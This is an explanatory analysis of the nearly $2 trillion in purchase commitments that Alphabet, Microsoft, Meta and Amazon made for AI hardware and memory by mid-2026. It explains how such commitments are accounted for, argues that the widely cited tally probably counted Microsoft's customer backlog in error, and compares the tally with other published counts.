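# The nearly $2 trillion that large technology companies have committed to AI hardware and memory

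## What a purchase commitment is, and what the companies are buying

By the middle of 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had committed to spend about $1.97 trillion under contracts that their suppliers had not yet fulfilled. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reported the figure, which comes from a tally by the analyst Claus Aasholm. Alphabet had committed the most, at $811 billion. Apple, once the customer that chip and memory makers competed hardest to win, had committed about $57 billion.

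A purchase commitment is a contractual promise to buy goods or services that the seller has not yet delivered. Such commitments are routine, but these have drawn attention because they are so large and grew so quickly. By the same tally, Alphabet's total was only $140–150 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Memory chips make up a significant part of the $1.97 trillion, but the sum covers commitments of every kind, and Tom's Hardware advised treating it with caution.

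The four buyers are what the industry calls hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers and usually rent out computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent it out through their cloud businesses, while Meta runs its data centers mainly for its own services. Some counts add Oracle, a database company that has become a large cloud provider. Hyperscalers design much of their own equipment but manufacture almost none of it, so building a new AI data center starts with orders to other companies.

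### The parts of an AI server

AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI workloads, do the calculating. Nvidia sells the best-known accelerators, its GPUs, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Both companies outsource manufacturing to foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. Their main foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

An accelerator needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) meets this need by stacking layers of DRAM right beside the accelerator. DRAM is fast working memory that loses its contents when the power is off, and the server's main processor uses it in its ordinary form. Three companies dominate both HBM and ordinary DRAM: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The same three, along with others such as Sandisk, also make NAND, the flash memory in solid-state drives, which keeps its contents without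 power.

Thousands of accelerators must also work together on one task, which requires switches, cables and networking chips. Nvidia and Broadcom are large suppliers of these parts. Contract manufacturers assemble everything into servers and racks. Since all four hyperscalers design custom chips and servers, Tom's Hardware reckons that a significant portion of their commitments goes to these assembled systems. That makes it hard to say who ultimately gets the money. A hyperscaler that buys an Nvidia accelerator pays for the HBM inside it without signing a memory contract. If it designs its own chip, it has to secure the memory and factory time itself or through a partner.

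Memory will probably account for 15% to 30% of hyperscalers' data-center investment in 2026. The low end is based on figures from the consulting firm Deloitte. Servers account for about 60% of the estimated $38 billion cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center, and memory for about a quarter of the cost of parts in some high-end AI server racks, which together imply a share of about 15%. The high end is from a projection cited by Deloitte that memory will take roughly 30% of the investment in 2026 and 36% in 2027. Hyperscalers also buy ordinary servers and storage systems that contain a lot of memory, which may explain some of the gap. Memory's share of the purchase commitments may differ from its share of investment.

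### One order, from signature to depreciation

An invented example shows where a single order appears in a company's accounts. A hyperscaler agrees in March to buy servers for $100 million and cannot cancel. It pays a $10 million deposit in April, receives the servers in October, pays the remaining $90 million in December and switches the servers on in January. It expects them to last five years. Real orders are more complicated, with deliveries spread over months or years.

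| Step (invented figures, $ million) | Commitment still open | Liability to the supplier | Capex | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: both sides sign | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April: buyer pays the deposit | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| October: servers arrive | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| December: buyer pays the invoice | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| January: servers go into service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the next five years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

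In March nothing reaches the balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes, because the buyer has no servers yet and the supplier has not earned its money. US accounting rules do require companies to disclose "unconditional purchase obligations", meaning non-cancellable promises to pay for a fixed or minimum quantity. But 赵's *AI资本局*, citing a Morgan Stanley study, explains that such an obligation generally stays in the footnotes until the goods or services arrive, which is what "off-balance-sheet" means here. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* compares it to a family's agreement to rent a vacation house for the next five summers. The family owes something, but a bank will not treat it like the mortgage.

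The deposit is the first payment. It turns cash into another asset, a prepayment, and the table lists it as capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. But companies can report such payments elsewhere. In its annual report for the year to June 30, 2026, Microsoft disclosed that cash used for "other investing" rose by $22.2 billion, mainly "to facilitate the purchase of components". That line is separate from its additions to property and equipment, so a capex figure based only on those additions would leave the money out.

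The accounts change most at delivery, when the commitment ends and the company records the servers as a $100 million asset and the unpaid $90 million as a liability. Real companies carry little of this kind of debt relative to their commitments. Alphabet (2026) reported $16.2 billion of accrued purchases of property and equipment at June 30, 2026, about a fiftieth of the commitments it disclosed for the same date.

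Between October and January the servers are on the books but don't affect profit, because depreciation, the yearly expense that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life, starts only once the asset is ready for use. Alphabet says the wait between buying an asset and putting it into service ranges from months to years, and at the end of June it held $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service. In the first half of 2026 its capex was $80.6 billion and its depreciation was $13.6 billion. Its profits did not yet reflect most of the cost of what it had already bought, let alone what it had promised to buy.

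### Commitments and capex

The hypothetical order is recorded first as $100 million of commitments, then as $100 million of capex, and then as $100 million of expense, all for the same servers. Adding any two of these figures counts the same money twice.

The mistake is easier to make with real companies. Commitments on a given day don't overlap with capex up to that day, because the company hasn't yet paid for what it has committed to buy. But adding commitments to a capex forecast can count the same purchase twice. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reported that Alphabet expected capex of $195–205 billion for the whole of 2026. Any server that Alphabet had on order on June 30 and paid for by December is in both that forecast and the $811 billion. Adding up commitments from successive quarters also counts purchases more than once, because a contract that runs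 to 2030 appears in every quarterly total until the supplier has delivered.

Some commitments never become capex at all. Alphabet's include licences for content and contracts for electricity, which are running costs, and components for inventory.

The two figures also cover different periods. Capex covers one quarter or one year, while a commitment lasts as long as its contract, and buyers who fear a shortage sign long contracts. On average, Alphabet's commitments come due much later than Microsoft's. Of the $811.0 billion that Alphabet disclosed for June 30, only $200.7 billion was short-term. It expected most of its supply agreements to run through 2030, and some energy contracts reach 2054. Microsoft listed $194.1 billion as purchase commitments on the same date and expected to pay $169.0 billion of it by June 2027.

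Press comparisons often set many years of commitments against a single year of spending, which can make the commitments look alarming. MBI Deep Dives' *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns* quotes a Wall Street Journal analysis that compared some $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at nine technology companies with about $600 billion of capex over a year, a ratio of five to one.

### Leases that have not begun, and backlog

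That $3 trillion also includes leases, which are a different kind of commitment. Hyperscalers often lease data centers before developers finish building them. Until a building is available for use, its lease has "not yet commenced", and the tenant discloses the future rent in the notes to its financial statements without recording a liability. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of such leases on June 30, 2026, mostly for data centers. They start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and last up to 20 years. BTW Media notes that some still depend on conditions in the contract.

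Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at the end of 2025. By the summer of 2026, the five companies' total was about $1.09 trillion, according to a Reuters analysis in The Spokesman-Review, *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). The companies had recognized about $285 billion of lease liabilities on their balance sheets. Reuters cautioned against simply adding the $1.09 trillion to their debts. That total includes the full amount of a rent payment due in fifteen years, while recognized liabilities are recorded at present value, which shrinks distant payments.

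In late October 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reported a Bloomberg tally for five companies. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* divided the total into about $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchase commitments. This tally and the August figure of nearly $2 trillion cover different companies and different kinds of contract, so the gap between them does not show that commitments grew by half in a few months.

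Backlog, by contrast, is revenue that customers have contracted to pay a company but that the company has not yet earned. Accountants call it "remaining performance obligations". When a hyperscaler signs a contract for memory, the amount is a commitment for the hyperscaler and backlog for the memory maker. Hyperscalers are also sellers, as when a business reserves computing from Google Cloud. Sean (2026), in *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment*, warns that the same words in a footnote can refer to either buying or selling. A "take-or-pay" clause, which requires a buyer to pay for an agreed minimum even without taking delivery, can bind a hyperscaler to an energy company or a cloud customer to a hyperscaler.

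Alphabet publishes all four figures. It gave the June backlog on its earnings call (Alphabet, 2026), and ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* reported the September backlog. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) cites the other September figures from the company's quarterly report.

| Alphabet, $ billion | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
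| Purchase commitments and other contractual obligations | 811.0 | 924.4 |
| Capex since January 1 | 80.6 | 132.0 |
| Leases not yet commenced | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Google Cloud backlog | 514 | 561 |

Subtracting the backlog from the commitments would reveal little about how much of the spending is a gamble, because backlog is measured in selling prices and commitments in costs. Google also buys equipment that no cloud customer has ordered, for its own search engine, advertising and AI models. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* excludes from backlog any contract that customers can cancel or that had an original term of a year or less, although some of those contracts will surely bring in revenue.

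### Where the companies disclose their commitments

Listed companies in the United States file a detailed annual report, the 10-K, and a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of their fiscal year. Commitments can appear in the notes to the financial statements and in management's discussion of the business, in the passage on how much cash the company will need.

The two places can give different totals for the same company on the same day. Alphabet's totals for June 30 differ by $104 billion. In its notes, Alphabet reported $707.0 billion, counting only contracts with more than a year left to run. In its discussion of cash requirements, it reported a broader total of $811.0 billion, which includes open purchase orders. Both figures are correct. Axios, drawing on Morgan Stanley, published the first, and Tom's Hardware published the second.

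Definitions also differ between companies. Sean notes that Amazon leaves out open orders for normal operations that it can generally cancel. Microsoft includes open purchase orders but lists construction contracts separately. Where a price or quantity can vary, Meta and Amazon count only the minimum, while Alphabet used the maximum contractual limits in its note for September. Microsoft's report for that quarter gives no total for purchase commitments, so the October tally combines Microsoft's purchase and construction orders from June with newer figures from other companies.

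## How the $1.97 trillion was added up

Claus Aasholm runs Semiconductor Business Intelligence, a newsletter and consultancy that follows the chip industry and its suppliers. He used to work in the industry, and in *The Semiconductor Industry Overview, Q4-25* (Aasholm, 2026) he says he went independent because he was frustrated with executives who rejected data that did not fit their vision of the company. He updates his figures for the whole supply chain after every quarter and keeps most of them for his consulting work. Evertiq's *The semiconductor industry as it is, not as it is told*, a write-up of his talk in Zürich, describes how he compares what executives tell investors with the underlying numbers. He once checked 25 companies this way, and all of them had reported a great quarter, above-average results and a gain in market share, which cannot be true of everyone.

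In his overview, he warns that industry statistics may count a memory chip twice, first when Nvidia buys it and again when Nvidia sells a server containing it. But he also writes that he does not worry about "right" or "wrong" research, only about useful research, and that he can cut his numbers in any way that gives him insight. That is reasonable for a consultant who wants to know which way the industry is moving, but nobody can safely compare one of his totals with someone else's without first finding out what each includes.

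### The four companies in the sum

The total combines four companies' commitments at the end of the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware lists $811 billion for Alphabet, about $678 billion for Microsoft, about $349.3 billion for Meta and about $130 billion for Amazon. These add up to $1.968 trillion, and Alphabet and Microsoft account for about three-quarters of it.

Apple's $57 billion appears on the same chart for comparison but is not part of the sum. If Aasholm had included it, the total would have passed $2 trillion. The article also mentions $119 billion of commitments at Nvidia, which are not in the sum either.

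The chart's figures cover commitments of every kind, but Aasholm presented it as a chart about memory, which could seriously mislead readers. As the article points out, $1.968 trillion would be an absurdly large amount for memory and storage alone. The article says that contract manufacturing and memory chips together make up a huge portion of the total, but it gives no figure for either.

The buyers have not disclosed how much of the $1.97 trillion is for memory. The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, whose piece Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished, asked Alphabet whether its commitments included memory chips, and the company declined to comment. He assumes that they do. According to Bryant, Micron had agreements covering at least $100 billion of future revenue, and Sandisk had at least $42 billion of commitments from three unnamed customers. Together, those sums equal about 7% of the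 $1.97 trillion, but this is not a reliable estimate of memory's share. The real share could well be higher, since Samsung and SK hynix have also been signing long-term contracts, but some of the memory makers' customers may not be among the four companies in the tally.

Tom's Hardware urged caution because the commitments are approximate and span many years, though it said they still show where the industry is heading. Its warning about precision is sensible, but the larger problem is that one of the four figures seems to measure something different from the other three.

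### The Microsoft figure

Two of the four numbers are easy to trace. Alphabet's is the $811.0 billion from its discussion of cash requirements. Meta's matches the figure in Bryant's column, almost $350 billion in short-term and long-term non-cancellable commitments at the end of June. Amazon's is a round number, but it is small enough that an error of $10 billion or $20 billion would hardly change the total.

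Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30, the date of the tally, so its annual report has a full table of what it owed under contracts that day. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) lists the following payments.

| Microsoft's contractual obligations at June 30, 2026, $ billion | Due by June 2027 | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of long-term debt | 9.3 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
| Interest on that debt | 1.4 | 24.1 | 25.6 |
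| Construction commitments | 29.8 | 4.7 | 34.6 |
| Leases, including interest | 32.4 | 411.1 | 443.5 |
| Purchase commitments | 169.0 | 25.1 | 194.1 |
| Total | 241.9 | 501.9 | 743.8 |

The purchase commitments, mainly related to data centers, are less than a third of the $678 billion in the tally. Adding the construction contracts, which are also promises to pay for something not yet delivered, brings the figure to $228.6 billion, so most of the $678 billion must have come from elsewhere.

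Leases are by far the largest line in the table, and that line seems to combine leases that have not yet begun with leases already running. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, which leaves about $114 billion for those already running. The $114 billion is consistent with the $88.5 billion of lease liabilities that Reuters, in The Spokesman-Review, found on Microsoft's balance sheet, because the balance sheet records future rent at present value, which is lower than the total rent due.

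Microsoft's purchase commitments, construction and leases add up to $672.1 billion, about $6 billion less than the roughly $678 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for the company. Replacing construction with debt repayment gives $683.7 billion, which is about $6 billion too high and would be an odd sum to use. No other combination of lines comes closer. The $672.1 billion total could still be the basis for the figure, because Tom's Hardware's number is approximate and a value read off a chart can easily be off by 1%.

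However, the figure exactly matches another in Microsoft's results for the same quarter. Microsoft (2026) reported that its "commercial remaining performance obligation" had increased 84% to $678 billion. This is Microsoft's backlog with business customers. The "obligation" is its duty to deliver cloud services and software, for which the customers pay Microsoft. Someone collecting figures labelled "obligations" from many companies' reports could easily include it by mistake. It may be relevant that Tom's Hardware calls Alphabet's figure "total purchase commitments" but Microsoft's "total obligations".

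An earlier total points the other way. In his Zürich talk, as Evertiq reported it, Aasholm said that the largest buyers' purchase commitments had risen from around $250 billion to $600 billion in recent quarters. Microsoft's backlog grew 84% to $678 billion, so it was already about $368 billion in June 2025. The August tally puts Alphabet at $140–150 billion in the third quarter of that year. Together, those amounts would make up more than $500 billion of the $600 billion, leaving very little for Meta, Amazon and any other large buyer. The $600 billion therefore looks too small to have included the backlog, although it may have covered a different list of companies. Either the backlog was added to the series later or the match is a coincidence. A late switch from purchase commitments to backlog would also produce a steep rise for Microsoft like the one the article describes.

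Microsoft's figure is more likely to be its backlog than its purchases plus leases, because it matches the backlog to the nearest billion and the date is the same, though this is an inference. Which of the two it is matters for understanding the error but much less for correcting it. If the figure is the backlog, the tally adds money that customers will pay Microsoft to money that the other three companies will pay their suppliers. If it is purchases plus leases, the tally includes Microsoft's leases but not the other three companies'. Alphabet's $811 billion excludes $85.2 billion of leases that had not begun, and Meta's $349.3 billion excludes $279 billion of them.

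### The sum on a common basis

Putting Microsoft's own purchase commitments into the tally lowers the total by about half a trillion dollars.

| $ billion, June 30, 2026 | As published | With Microsoft's purchase commitments | With its construction contracts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 811 | 811 | 811 |
| Microsoft | 678 | 194 | 229 |
| Meta | 349 | 349 | 349 |
| Amazon | 130 | 130 | 130 |
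| Total | 1,968 | 1,484 | 1,519 |

The last column, which includes Microsoft's construction contracts, is probably the fairer comparison. Bryant lists data centers among Meta's commitments, so leaving those contracts out may understate Microsoft's commitments relative to Meta's. The published total is about 30% too high whether or not they are included.

The corrected sum still combines figures that aren't fully comparable, because the companies define their commitments differently. It may also include some double counting among the four companies. Bryant writes that Meta's commitments are mostly for cloud computing from other companies. If one of those companies is Google, Microsoft or Amazon, the sum includes both what Meta will pay for the computing and what the supplier will pay for the servers that provide it.

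The correction increases Alphabet's lead, raising its share from about 41% of the published total to more than half of the corrected one. Microsoft falls from second place to third, behind Meta. On the corrected figures, Alphabet and Microsoft together make up about two-thirds of the commitments, not the overwhelming majority that Tom's Hardware reported. Alphabet and Meta make up more than three-quarters.

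The finding that commitments are growing very fast also holds up, though it depends heavily on Alphabet, whose figure rose by more than $660 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. That increase is larger than the entire correction to Microsoft's figure.

The contrast with Apple also holds, though it is weaker. The four companies' commitments are about 26 times Apple's, compared with about 35 times using the published total. Much of the remaining gap reflects the length of the contracts. Of Apple's roughly $57 billion, $56.2 billion is payable within twelve months. Alphabet's short-term commitments were $200.7 billion, and Microsoft expected to pay $169.0 billion of its purchase commitments by June 2027. Over about a year, Alphabet and Microsoft had therefore each committed three to four times as much as Apple. That is a large difference, but far smaller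 than the fourteen-to-one ratio between Alphabet's full $811 billion and Apple's total.

The article also concludes that memory has become a strategic asset, that its makers are gaining pricing power, and that demand will probably push them to build more factories. These conclusions may all be right, but the tally offers little support for them because none of its figures separates memory from everything else. The memory makers' own contracts and prices are better evidence.

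### Why other counts give different totals

Several other counts appeared in 2026, and their totals differ by more than a trillion dollars. Bloomberg published one in July and another in October, Bryant made one for his column, and Morgan Stanley produced one in August. The totals differ mainly because the counts cover different companies and only some include leases.

| Count, $ trillion | Companies | Purchases | Leases not yet begun | Total |
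|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aasholm's tally, August | Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | 1.97 | Not intended | 1.97 |
| The same tally, corrected | The same four | 1.48–1.52 | None | 1.48–1.52 |
| Bloomberg, July | The same four | Included | Included | Nearly 2.4 |
| Bryant, July | The main hyperscalers | Included | Included | More than 2.5 |
| Morgan Stanley, August | The same four, Oracle, Nvidia, Broadcom | 1.7 | 1.1 (hyperscalers only) | About 2.8 |
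| Bloomberg, October | The same four and Oracle | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

Bloomberg's July count is the most useful check on the tally because it covers the same four companies at almost the same date. 聯合新聞網's *四大CSP支出衝2.4兆美元* reports that Alphabet accounted for $902 billion of that count, made up of purchase commitments, other contractual obligations and leases that had not begun. Meta accounted for nearly $700 billion, about half of it for data-center leases.

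Adding up figures from other sources gives totals close to these amounts. Alphabet's $811.0 billion and its $85.2 billion of leases make $896 billion, slightly below Bloomberg's figure. Meta had $349.3 billion of purchases and $279 billion of leases at the end of June, and Reuters found that it signed another $68 billion of data-center leases in July, for a total of $696 billion. Bloomberg evidently counted the July leases, because the total without them is only $628 billion.

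Doing the same for all four companies gives about $900 billion of leases. Adding the corrected $1.48 trillion of purchases gives $2.38 trillion, which fits a total of "nearly $2.4 trillion". Using the tally's figure of $678 billion for Microsoft's purchases would give $2.87 trillion. The match is not proof, since Amazon's leases include warehouses, offices and aircraft, and Bloomberg may have treated them differently. But the tally's Microsoft figure would fit the total only if the other amounts were much lower.

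The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* (2026) lists Amazon's $220 billion capital budget for the year alongside the other companies' commitments as if they were the same kind of figure, but a budget is a plan that the company can cut. Calling the whole amount AI spending is also an overstatement. 聯合新聞網 notes that Meta's commitments include consumer hardware from its Reality Labs division, and that Amazon's and Alphabet's include content licences.

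Bryant's total of more than $2.5 trillion also adds promised purchases to leases that had not begun. He does not list the companies in the text of his column, but he discusses Oracle, whose leases alone were worth $260 billion. If he included Oracle, that would explain why his total is higher than Bloomberg's. He also cites Alphabet's narrower figure of $707 billion, and using it would have lowered his total by about $100 billion.

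Morgan Stanley counted purchases and leases separately, so its figures are easier to compare with the tally. Axios reported that the bank found $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at seven companies, including the chip suppliers Nvidia and Broadcom, and $1.1 trillion of leases at the five hyperscalers. The purchase total looks lower than Aasholm's even though it covers three more companies. Morgan Stanley used $707 billion for Alphabet, which explains only $104 billion of the gap. The rest is hard to explain unless its figure for Microsoft was also much smaller. With Alphabet at $707 billion and Microsoft at $678 billion, the four companies in the tally would have $1.86 trillion of commitments, more than Morgan Stanley found at all seven. If Microsoft's figure was $194 billion, the four would have $1.38 trillion. Adding Nvidia's $119 billion brings that to about $1.5 trillion, which leaves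 about $200 billion for Broadcom, Oracle and any differences in definition.

Including suppliers also brings back the double counting that Aasholm warned about. If Microsoft orders servers from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders the memory for them from SK hynix, the memory is counted twice, once in the price of Microsoft's servers and again in Nvidia's commitment. The total is still valid as a sum of what each company has promised to pay, but it overstates how much equipment the industry as a whole has on order.

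The total depends almost as much on the date of the count as on what is counted. Bryant calculated that Alphabet's $707 billion was about $475 billion more than the company had reported one quarter earlier, so a count using March figures would have missed most of it. In March, Fortune (2026) put the five hyperscalers' total commitments at $969 billion, more than two-thirds of it for leases that had not begun. That figure is a poor baseline for measuring the tally's growth, because the tally's figures for Alphabet and Meta exclude such leases.

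Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari* puts Bloomberg's October count at $3.2 trillion, excluding debt and leases already running. According to Al Bayan, Alphabet's part had passed $1 trillion and Meta's $800 billion. Leases made up slightly less than half of Meta's part, it reports.

Again, the $1.9 trillion of purchases can't include $678 billion at Microsoft. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, and Meta's part implies more than $400 billion. Adding $678 billion for Microsoft would bring the total for these three companies above $2 trillion, before counting Amazon or Oracle.

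By October, "nearly $2 trillion" had become a fair description of the five hyperscalers' purchase commitments. The corrected June figure for four of them, including Microsoft's construction contracts, was $1.52 trillion. The October total was roughly $380 billion higher. Alphabet's new commitments account for $113 billion of the increase and Meta's for at least $50 billion. The remaining $200 billion or so comes from adding Oracle and from changes at Amazon.

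## What Alphabet, Meta and Amazon say they have promised to buy

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon make up $1.29 trillion of the August tally. By September 30, 2026, their commitments had grown to about $1.63 trillion: $924.4 billion at Alphabet, $454.5 billion at Meta and $254.4 billion at Amazon. These totals cover somewhat different things. Alphabet has mostly reserved its suppliers' production for years ahead, while much of Meta's money will pay for computing it rents from other companies. Amazon's total excludes many of its orders.

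### Alphabet

Most of the $707.0 billion that Alphabet had promised under multi-year contracts at June 30 was for long-term supply agreements. These secure production capacity for "technical infrastructure and inventory components", according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Technical infrastructure is the company's term for the servers, network equipment and data centers it runs, while inventory components go into products it sells. The rest was for energy contracts and content licences. The licences are a small part, at $7.7 billion in Alphabet's year-end note on *Commitments and Contingencies*. The other $104.0 billion of the $811.0 billion total was mainly open purchase orders, which suppliers had not yet filled.

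The $200.7 billion that Alphabet classed as short-term must include all $104.0 billion of the shorter contracts, so only about $97 billion of the multi-year contracts was due by the middle of 2027, and about $610 billion was due later. If Alphabet paid that $610 billion evenly from then until the end of 2030, when it expected to have completed most of the supply agreements, it would pay about $174 billion a year. The actual annual figure is somewhat lower because some energy contracts run much longer.

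Even so, that is a lot compared with what Alphabet spends on servers today. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) puts servers at about 60% of Alphabet's capex, which is roughly $120 billion in 2026. Alphabet has therefore contracted for parts to build faster than it does now, parts to sell to others, or both.

The total excludes Alphabet's data-center leases that had not begun, its short-term lease costing about $5.8 billion, and its agreement to invest $20.0 billion in a private company if that company meets certain targets by 2030. It also excludes power contracts without a fixed or minimum payment.

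The largest omission after the leases is a set of guarantees called backstops. Google promises to pay if other companies default on data center leases or orders for power equipment. If the default is on a data center lease, Google can take over the lease and use the building or sublet it. At the end of June, backstops could have cost Google up to $51.4 billion, and it had agreed to provide an estimated $24.1 billion more in backstops. The combined amount rose from $75.5 billion to $98.5 billion by September 30. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, takes the later figure from the company's next filing. Google will owe this money only if others fail to pay, so it makes sense to count it separately from firm purchases.

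### Alphabet's jump in the second quarter

The published starting points for Alphabet's growth range from $7.7 billion to about $232 billion, partly because they cover different contracts.

| Date | $ billion | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | 140–150 | All purchase commitments, according to Tom's Hardware |
| December 31, 2025 | 7.7 | Content licences only |
| March 31, 2026 | About 232 | Unclear; implied by Chris Bryant's column |
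| June 30, 2026 | 707.0 | Contracts with more than a year to run |
| June 30, 2026 | 811.0 | All purchase commitments |
| September 30, 2026 | 802.1 | Contracts with more than a year to run |
| September 30, 2026 | 924.4 | All purchase commitments |

If Tom's Hardware is right about September 2025, Alphabet already had well over $100 billion of other commitments by then, which its year-end note did not cover. Its total commitments would therefore have grown much less in six months than the ninetyfold difference between $7.7 billion and $707.0 billion suggests.

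It is less clear what the March figure covers. Bryant calculated a quarterly increase of about $475 billion, which implies a starting point of about $232 billion. If that was the total for all commitments, it should be compared with $811.0 billion, and the increase was about $579 billion. If it covered only multi-year contracts, those grew by about $475 billion. Either way, Alphabet added more in the three months to June than it had outstanding at the start of that period.

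New multi-year supply agreements explain most of the jump. Shorter orders came to only $104.0 billion in June, so they could account for no more than that. Alphabet could also have begun to disclose contracts it had signed earlier. That might explain the growth of the figure in its note, but it is less likely to explain the growth of the wider total, which should already have included those contracts.

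The new agreements hardly affected spending plans for 2026. In July, Kataria reports, Alphabet raised its capex guidance for the year by $15 billion, to $195–205 billion, though its commitments had just risen by more than thirty times that amount.

Some of the increase is for hardware that Google will sell. Google has long rented out computing on its TPUs, and now it also sells complete TPU systems. It records TPUs in its own data centers as capex and those it intends to sell as inventory. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10.0 billion at the end of June. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reported that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told analysts in October that TPU sales had become a meaningful contributor to his business. IBTimes UK also mentions higher spending on inventory to support those sales.

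Alphabet's disclosed commitments do not separate parts for sale from parts for its own data centers. Parts for sale are probably the smaller share. Alphabet spent $7.7 billion of cash building up inventory in the first half of 2026, compared with $80.6 billion on capex. That comparison understates TPU sales, because systems leave inventory once customers receive them. But sales would have to grow far faster than Google's own use to account for most of the supply agreements.

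Large cloud customers are another possible reason for the jump. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may be the biggest user of TPUs after Google. It has a $114.5 billion agreement with Google Cloud through 2033, according to Mint's *Alphabet swaps buybacks for data centers. Wall Street is getting nervous*. Google needs chips and memory to serve a customer of that size, so the agreement may have encouraged it to sign long supply contracts. But the agreement cannot explain most of the jump, because it is worth only about a quarter of $475 billion, and Anthropic's payments should exceed what Google spends on the hardware.

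Google could also have to buy back up to $6.6 billion of the TPU systems it has sold, because some customers can return them at a price set in advance, according to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*.

### Alphabet since June

Alphabet's total rose by another $113.4 billion in the third quarter. Nearly 90% of the increase is due in more than a year, since the part due within a year grew only from $200.7 billion to $213.4 billion. The supply agreements now run through 2032, Sean reports, and Alphabet expects to make the large majority of the payments by the end of 2031.

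In the September figures, Alphabet had $711.0 billion due after September 2027. Spread evenly to the end of 2031, that is about $167 billion a year, slightly less than the $174 billion calculated from the June figures. The new contracts seem to have extended Alphabet's buying by about a year without raising the yearly amount.

Part of the increase may not be new buying. In its September note, Alphabet counted variable contracts at their maximum, according to Sean, whereas in June it counted only the minimum. A contract with a wide gap between the two would have raised the total even if Google had ordered nothing more.

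### Meta

Meta reports a single total for contracts it cannot cancel, which rose from $349.3 billion on June 30 to $454.5 billion on September 30. Most of the September amount is tied to AI infrastructure, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). Sean lists cloud capacity from other companies first, then servers and network equipment, energy for data centers, and hardware for Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses.

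Meta's $454.5 billion total is hard to compare with its capex because it includes rented cloud capacity. A purchased server counts as capex, but cloud capacity is usually an operating cost, which Meta records as it uses the service.

Meta owes $45.9 billion of the total in the last three months of 2026, $121.4 billion in 2027, and the remaining $287.3 billion (63%) in later years. The fourth-quarter amount is well above the $34.9 billion in capex that Meta (2026) reported for the third quarter. Meta may be planning to spend more on equipment at the end of the year, but running costs such as cloud rental probably account for much of the difference.

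| Meta, $ billion | Non-cancellable commitments | Leases not yet commenced |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | 28.0 | 52.6 |
| March 31, 2026 | 237.7 | 182.9 |
| June 30, 2026 | 349.3 | 279 |
| September 30, 2026 | 454.5 | 355.7 |

The first two rows come from Meta's notes, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2025) and *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). OpenCapital's *Other Contractual Commitments* shows Meta's commitments staying between about $15 billion and $32 billion in the quarters it covers from mid-2022 to mid-2025. OpenCapital labels the series as payments due "thereafter", but its figure for June 2025 matches Meta's total, so the label is probably wrong. By September 30, 2025, the commitments had nearly tripled, to $81.2 billion.

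Meta's commitments have grown more steadily than Alphabet's since then. The company added about $156 billion in the six months to March 2026, $112 billion in the next quarter and $105 billion in the quarter after that. Including leases, its commitments are now about ten times what they were in June 2025.

Meta also seems to have changed what it is buying. In June 2025, it listed servers and network infrastructure first when describing its commitments. It has since listed rented cloud capacity first, which is consistent with Bryant's account. Renting lets Meta use data centers that others have already built or financed, but the contracts are as binding as an order for servers.

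The total excludes a few obligations. Meta has agreed to take up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, under an unusual term that reduces the amount if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. Meta also has clean-energy contracts lasting 9 to 25 years with no fixed volume, and it gives no total for them.

### Amazon

Amazon had $84.8 billion of "unconditional purchase obligations" at the end of 2025, according to its note on *Commitments and Contingencies*. Sean reports that these obligations had risen to $94.8 billion by September 30, 2026, and covered energy, digital content and software. Amazon separately reported $159.6 billion of agreements to buy property and equipment.

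Energy and content follow a very different payment schedule from equipment.

| Due in | Unconditional purchase obligations at December 31, 2025, $ billion | Property and equipment at September 30, 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 19.9 (full year) | 14.0 (last quarter) |
| 2027 | 8.9 | 63.9 |
| 2028 | 7.2 | 25.2 |
| 2029 | 6.7 | 25.4 |
| 2030 | 6.6 | 28.9 |
| Later | 35.5 | 2.2 |
| Total | 84.8 | 159.6 |

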